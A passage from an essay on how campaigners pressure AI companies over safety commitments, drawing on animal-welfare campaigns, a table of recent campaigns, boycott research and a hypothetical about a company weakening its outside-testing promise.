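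A safety framework has more in common with the Better Chicken Commitment, a demand on which the same advocates have mostly failed. This standard for chickens raised for meat requires more space, better housing, less cruel slaughter, slower-growing breeds and outside checks. Companies had kept only 6% of the pledges due by 2025, and 76% of the companies with such pledges had not reported their progress. In Britain, many have given the birds more space but resist the slower-growing breeds, which cost farmers more. Similarly, AI companies have published their frameworks but dropped the promise to pause.

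Karnofsky therefore thinks that working out the demand may be most of the job. Outsiders can't test and refine a safety measure as easily as a company can, so the company has a large say in what they ask of it. They can manage simpler demands, such as asking a company to publish its safety report on the day it releases a model. This takes little effort, and anyone can check whether the company has done it. But unlike freeing a hen from her cage, which helps her immediately, publishing a report on time makes nobody safer unless somebody reads it and acts on it.

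The two causes also differ in how much harm the laggards can do. When Costco went cage-free, its suppliers' hens were better off whatever Kroger did. A campaign that persuades two thirds of companies is a major success for animals, but in AI it could still leave people exposed to the worst developer.

### Campaigns against AI companies

The Midas Project has tried to put this kind of pressure on AI companies. It tracks changes to their policies. When the Seoul deadline for safety frameworks arrived in February 2025, it published a report card on each signatory. Other campaigners have used petitions, protests and hunger strikes. The table lists some of the clearer cases.

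| Campaign | Demand | Result | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Midas Project and others against xAI, 2025 | Publish the overdue safety framework | xAI published it about three months late | xAI had already promised it |
| A coalition of non-profits and former staff against OpenAI, 2024–25 | Keep the non-profit in control | OpenAI gave up its plan to end that control, but removed the cap on profits | Two attorneys general had power over the change |
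| PauseAI against Google DeepMind, 2025 | Publish safety reports on time | Google denied breaking its promise, then published a report with Gemini 3 Pro | Google had signed a European code that asks for such reports |
| Hunger strikers outside Anthropic and Google DeepMind, 2025 | Stop the race, or promise to pause if others do | Neither company agreed | – |
| Campaigners and governments against xAI, early 2026 | Stop Grok making sexual images of real people | xAI restricted the feature | Two countries had blocked Grok, and regulators had opened investigations |

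The companies mostly gave way when the demand was narrow and someone with legal power made it too. The OpenAI campaign is the most impressive example, because the company badly wanted the change that campaigners opposed and stood to gain from it. The Midas Project helped by making it easy for people to write to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. When OpenAI backed down in May 2025, it said it had listened to civic leaders and to those two offices. Campaigners probably mattered most by persuading officials to scrutinize a transaction that those officials could already block.

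Companies have sometimes yielded to demands that no official backed, as when OpenAI and Anthropic released former staff from their agreements not to criticise them. Both concessions were easy to make, and refusing risked offending the people the companies most needed to hire. Anthropic also responded quickly to bad publicity when it promised to rewrite its draft bill.

The hunger strikers asked for far more. One of them wanted Demis Hassabis to say that Google DeepMind would pause if its rivals did. In January 2026, Hassabis told an interviewer at Davos that he would support a pause if everyone joined it. Nobody has shown that the strike influenced him, and his remark doesn't commit Google DeepMind to pausing.

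This list is short, and nobody has counted the campaigns that failed without publicity. Advocacy groups also have a reason to claim credit for anything a company does after they ask for it. A fair test would require recording each demand before the campaign began and comparing the target with similar companies that nobody had approached.

### Why critics pick the better company

Brayden King and Mary-Hunter McDonnell's *Good Firms, Good Targets* examined boycotts of American companies between 1990 and 2005. It found that activists were more likely to boycott a company that the public admired and that advertised its own good works. This makes sense for the activists, since newspapers take more interest in accusations against an admired company than against one that people already dislike.

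Such companies also respond more, at least in words. In *Keeping Up Appearances* (2013), McDonnell and King studied 221 boycotts over the same years. Companies publicized their good works more after a boycott began, and the increase was larger for boycotts that got more press attention and for companies with better reputations. An announcement may report a change in conduct or substitute for one. Critics of Anthropic can therefore expect a quick, well-written reply, but they will have succeeded only if the company then changes what it does.

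Pressure may still have a lasting effect. McDonnell, King and Sarah Soule followed 300 large companies from 1993 to 2009. Companies that activists challenged repeatedly tended to set up board committees and public reports on social issues, partly to defend themselves. The committees and reports gave people inside and outside the companies new ways to hold them to account, and the companies became more receptive to later challenges. If AI companies are similar, a critic who wins only a new reporting requirement has made the next campaign easier.

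There is a good case for criticising the best company, because it is the most likely to change. But companies may learn to avoid criticism by promising nothing. Egg campaigners reduced that risk by treating the first pledge as the first in a series and taking it straight to the company's competitors. In AI, that would mean making the same demand of every developer on the same day, starting with the one most likely to agree, and publishing all the answers, including refusals.

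Criticism puts little pressure on a company that doesn't have a good reputation to protect. xAI, for example, restricted Grok's sexual images after governments had begun to block the product.

### Whether radicals help moderates

Tucker-Davis thinks reformers need radicals alongside them, because a call for a ban makes a smaller demand look reasonable. Researchers call radicals' effect on support for moderates the radical flank effect. Radicals could also reduce that support if the public comes to dislike the whole movement.

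Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) tested how radical groups affect support for moderate ones in *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions*. They ran two online experiments, one about animal rights and one about climate change, with 2,772 people in all. Everyone read the same description of a moderate group. The description of a second group in the same movement varied, including whether its aims were radical and whether it used radical tactics such as destroying property.

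People supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics. The contrast made the moderate group seem less extreme, so people identified with it more. Radical aims alone did not have this effect, which is a problem for Tucker-Davis, who recommends radical demands but does not discuss property damage.

Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern outside the laboratory when they surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway in November 2022. Support for the more moderate Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and the rise tended to come from people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. The change was small, and the study had no comparison group of people who had missed the news.

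Both studies measured what the public thought of campaigners, so neither shows that companies concede more when radicals are active. They also don't support the hope that a group such as PauseAI helps moderates simply by asking for more, since its aims are radical but its methods are mostly petitions and lawful protest. Violence against AI companies would be wrong and could bring a crackdown on every critic, and the experiments don't justify it.

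The effect could also benefit Anthropic instead of a moderate campaign group such as Encode, since both look moderate beside people who want to shut down every AI company. If the public compares Anthropic with its fiercest critics instead of with an independent safety group, radical protest might improve the company's standing. Researchers could test this by having people read about a disruptive protest and then asking their views of Anthropic, OpenAI and a moderate campaign group. Until somebody does, campaigners who want to help the moderates have little evidence for either joining the radicals or denouncing them.

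### A weaker framework that is still the strictest

Suppose company A has promised to let outside experts test every new model before release and publish what they find. Its new safety framework limits this promise to models that A considers much more capable than its last one, and allows A to hold back the findings for three months. Its rivals, B and C, promise no outside tests. A is now worse than it was but still better than B and C.

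| | Encourage the better company | Oppose every company | Judge each act and press for law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigner | Asks A to restore the promise, but spends most of the effort getting B and C to match even the weaker one | Cites the change as proof that voluntary promises fail, and asks governments for a halt | Criticises A by name, gives all three companies the same demand and deadline, and asks legislators to require the old version |
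| Job-seeker | Joins A if its whole record is still the best, after asking why it made the change | Turns down all three | Might take a job running A's safety tests, but not one training the models that may now escape outside testing |
| Donor | Pays for research that makes outside tests faster and cheaper, and may keep shares in A | Funds campaigns for a ban and owns no shares in any of them | Funds testers who take no money from the companies, and groups that draft the law |

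The encouraging campaigner can point out that outside testing at B and C would probably reduce the danger more than restoring the last part of A's promise. But this approach measures A against its rivals. If they don't improve, A can weaken its promise a little more each year and remain the strictest company in the industry. To prevent this, the campaigner has to set a minimum standard, before the next revision, that A must meet to keep their support.

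The opponent can't be disappointed in this way, but has little to offer A in return for restoring the promise, since they would oppose the company either way. That lack of leverage hurts the opponent's own cause. Someone who wants a halt has good reason to want the tests back, because outside testers might find the evidence that persuades a government to act.

The third campaigner's plan is closest to the egg campaigns, with a specific demand and a date. It will probably work on A, which has a reputation to protect, but may fail with B and C, so the campaigner also goes to legislators at the same time. The job-seeker in this column has the hardest decision, because A can move staff from testing to training after they arrive. The job-seeker could ask for the limits of the role in writing and, before signing, make sure that A will let them criticise it if they leave.

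Suppose A restores the promise after six weeks of bad publicity. The encouraging campaigner takes the news to B and C as evidence that the tests are practical. The opponent replies, correctly, that A can withdraw the promise again next year. Marriott, for example, pledged twice to go cage-free. The third campaigner therefore thanks A in public and keeps asking for the law.
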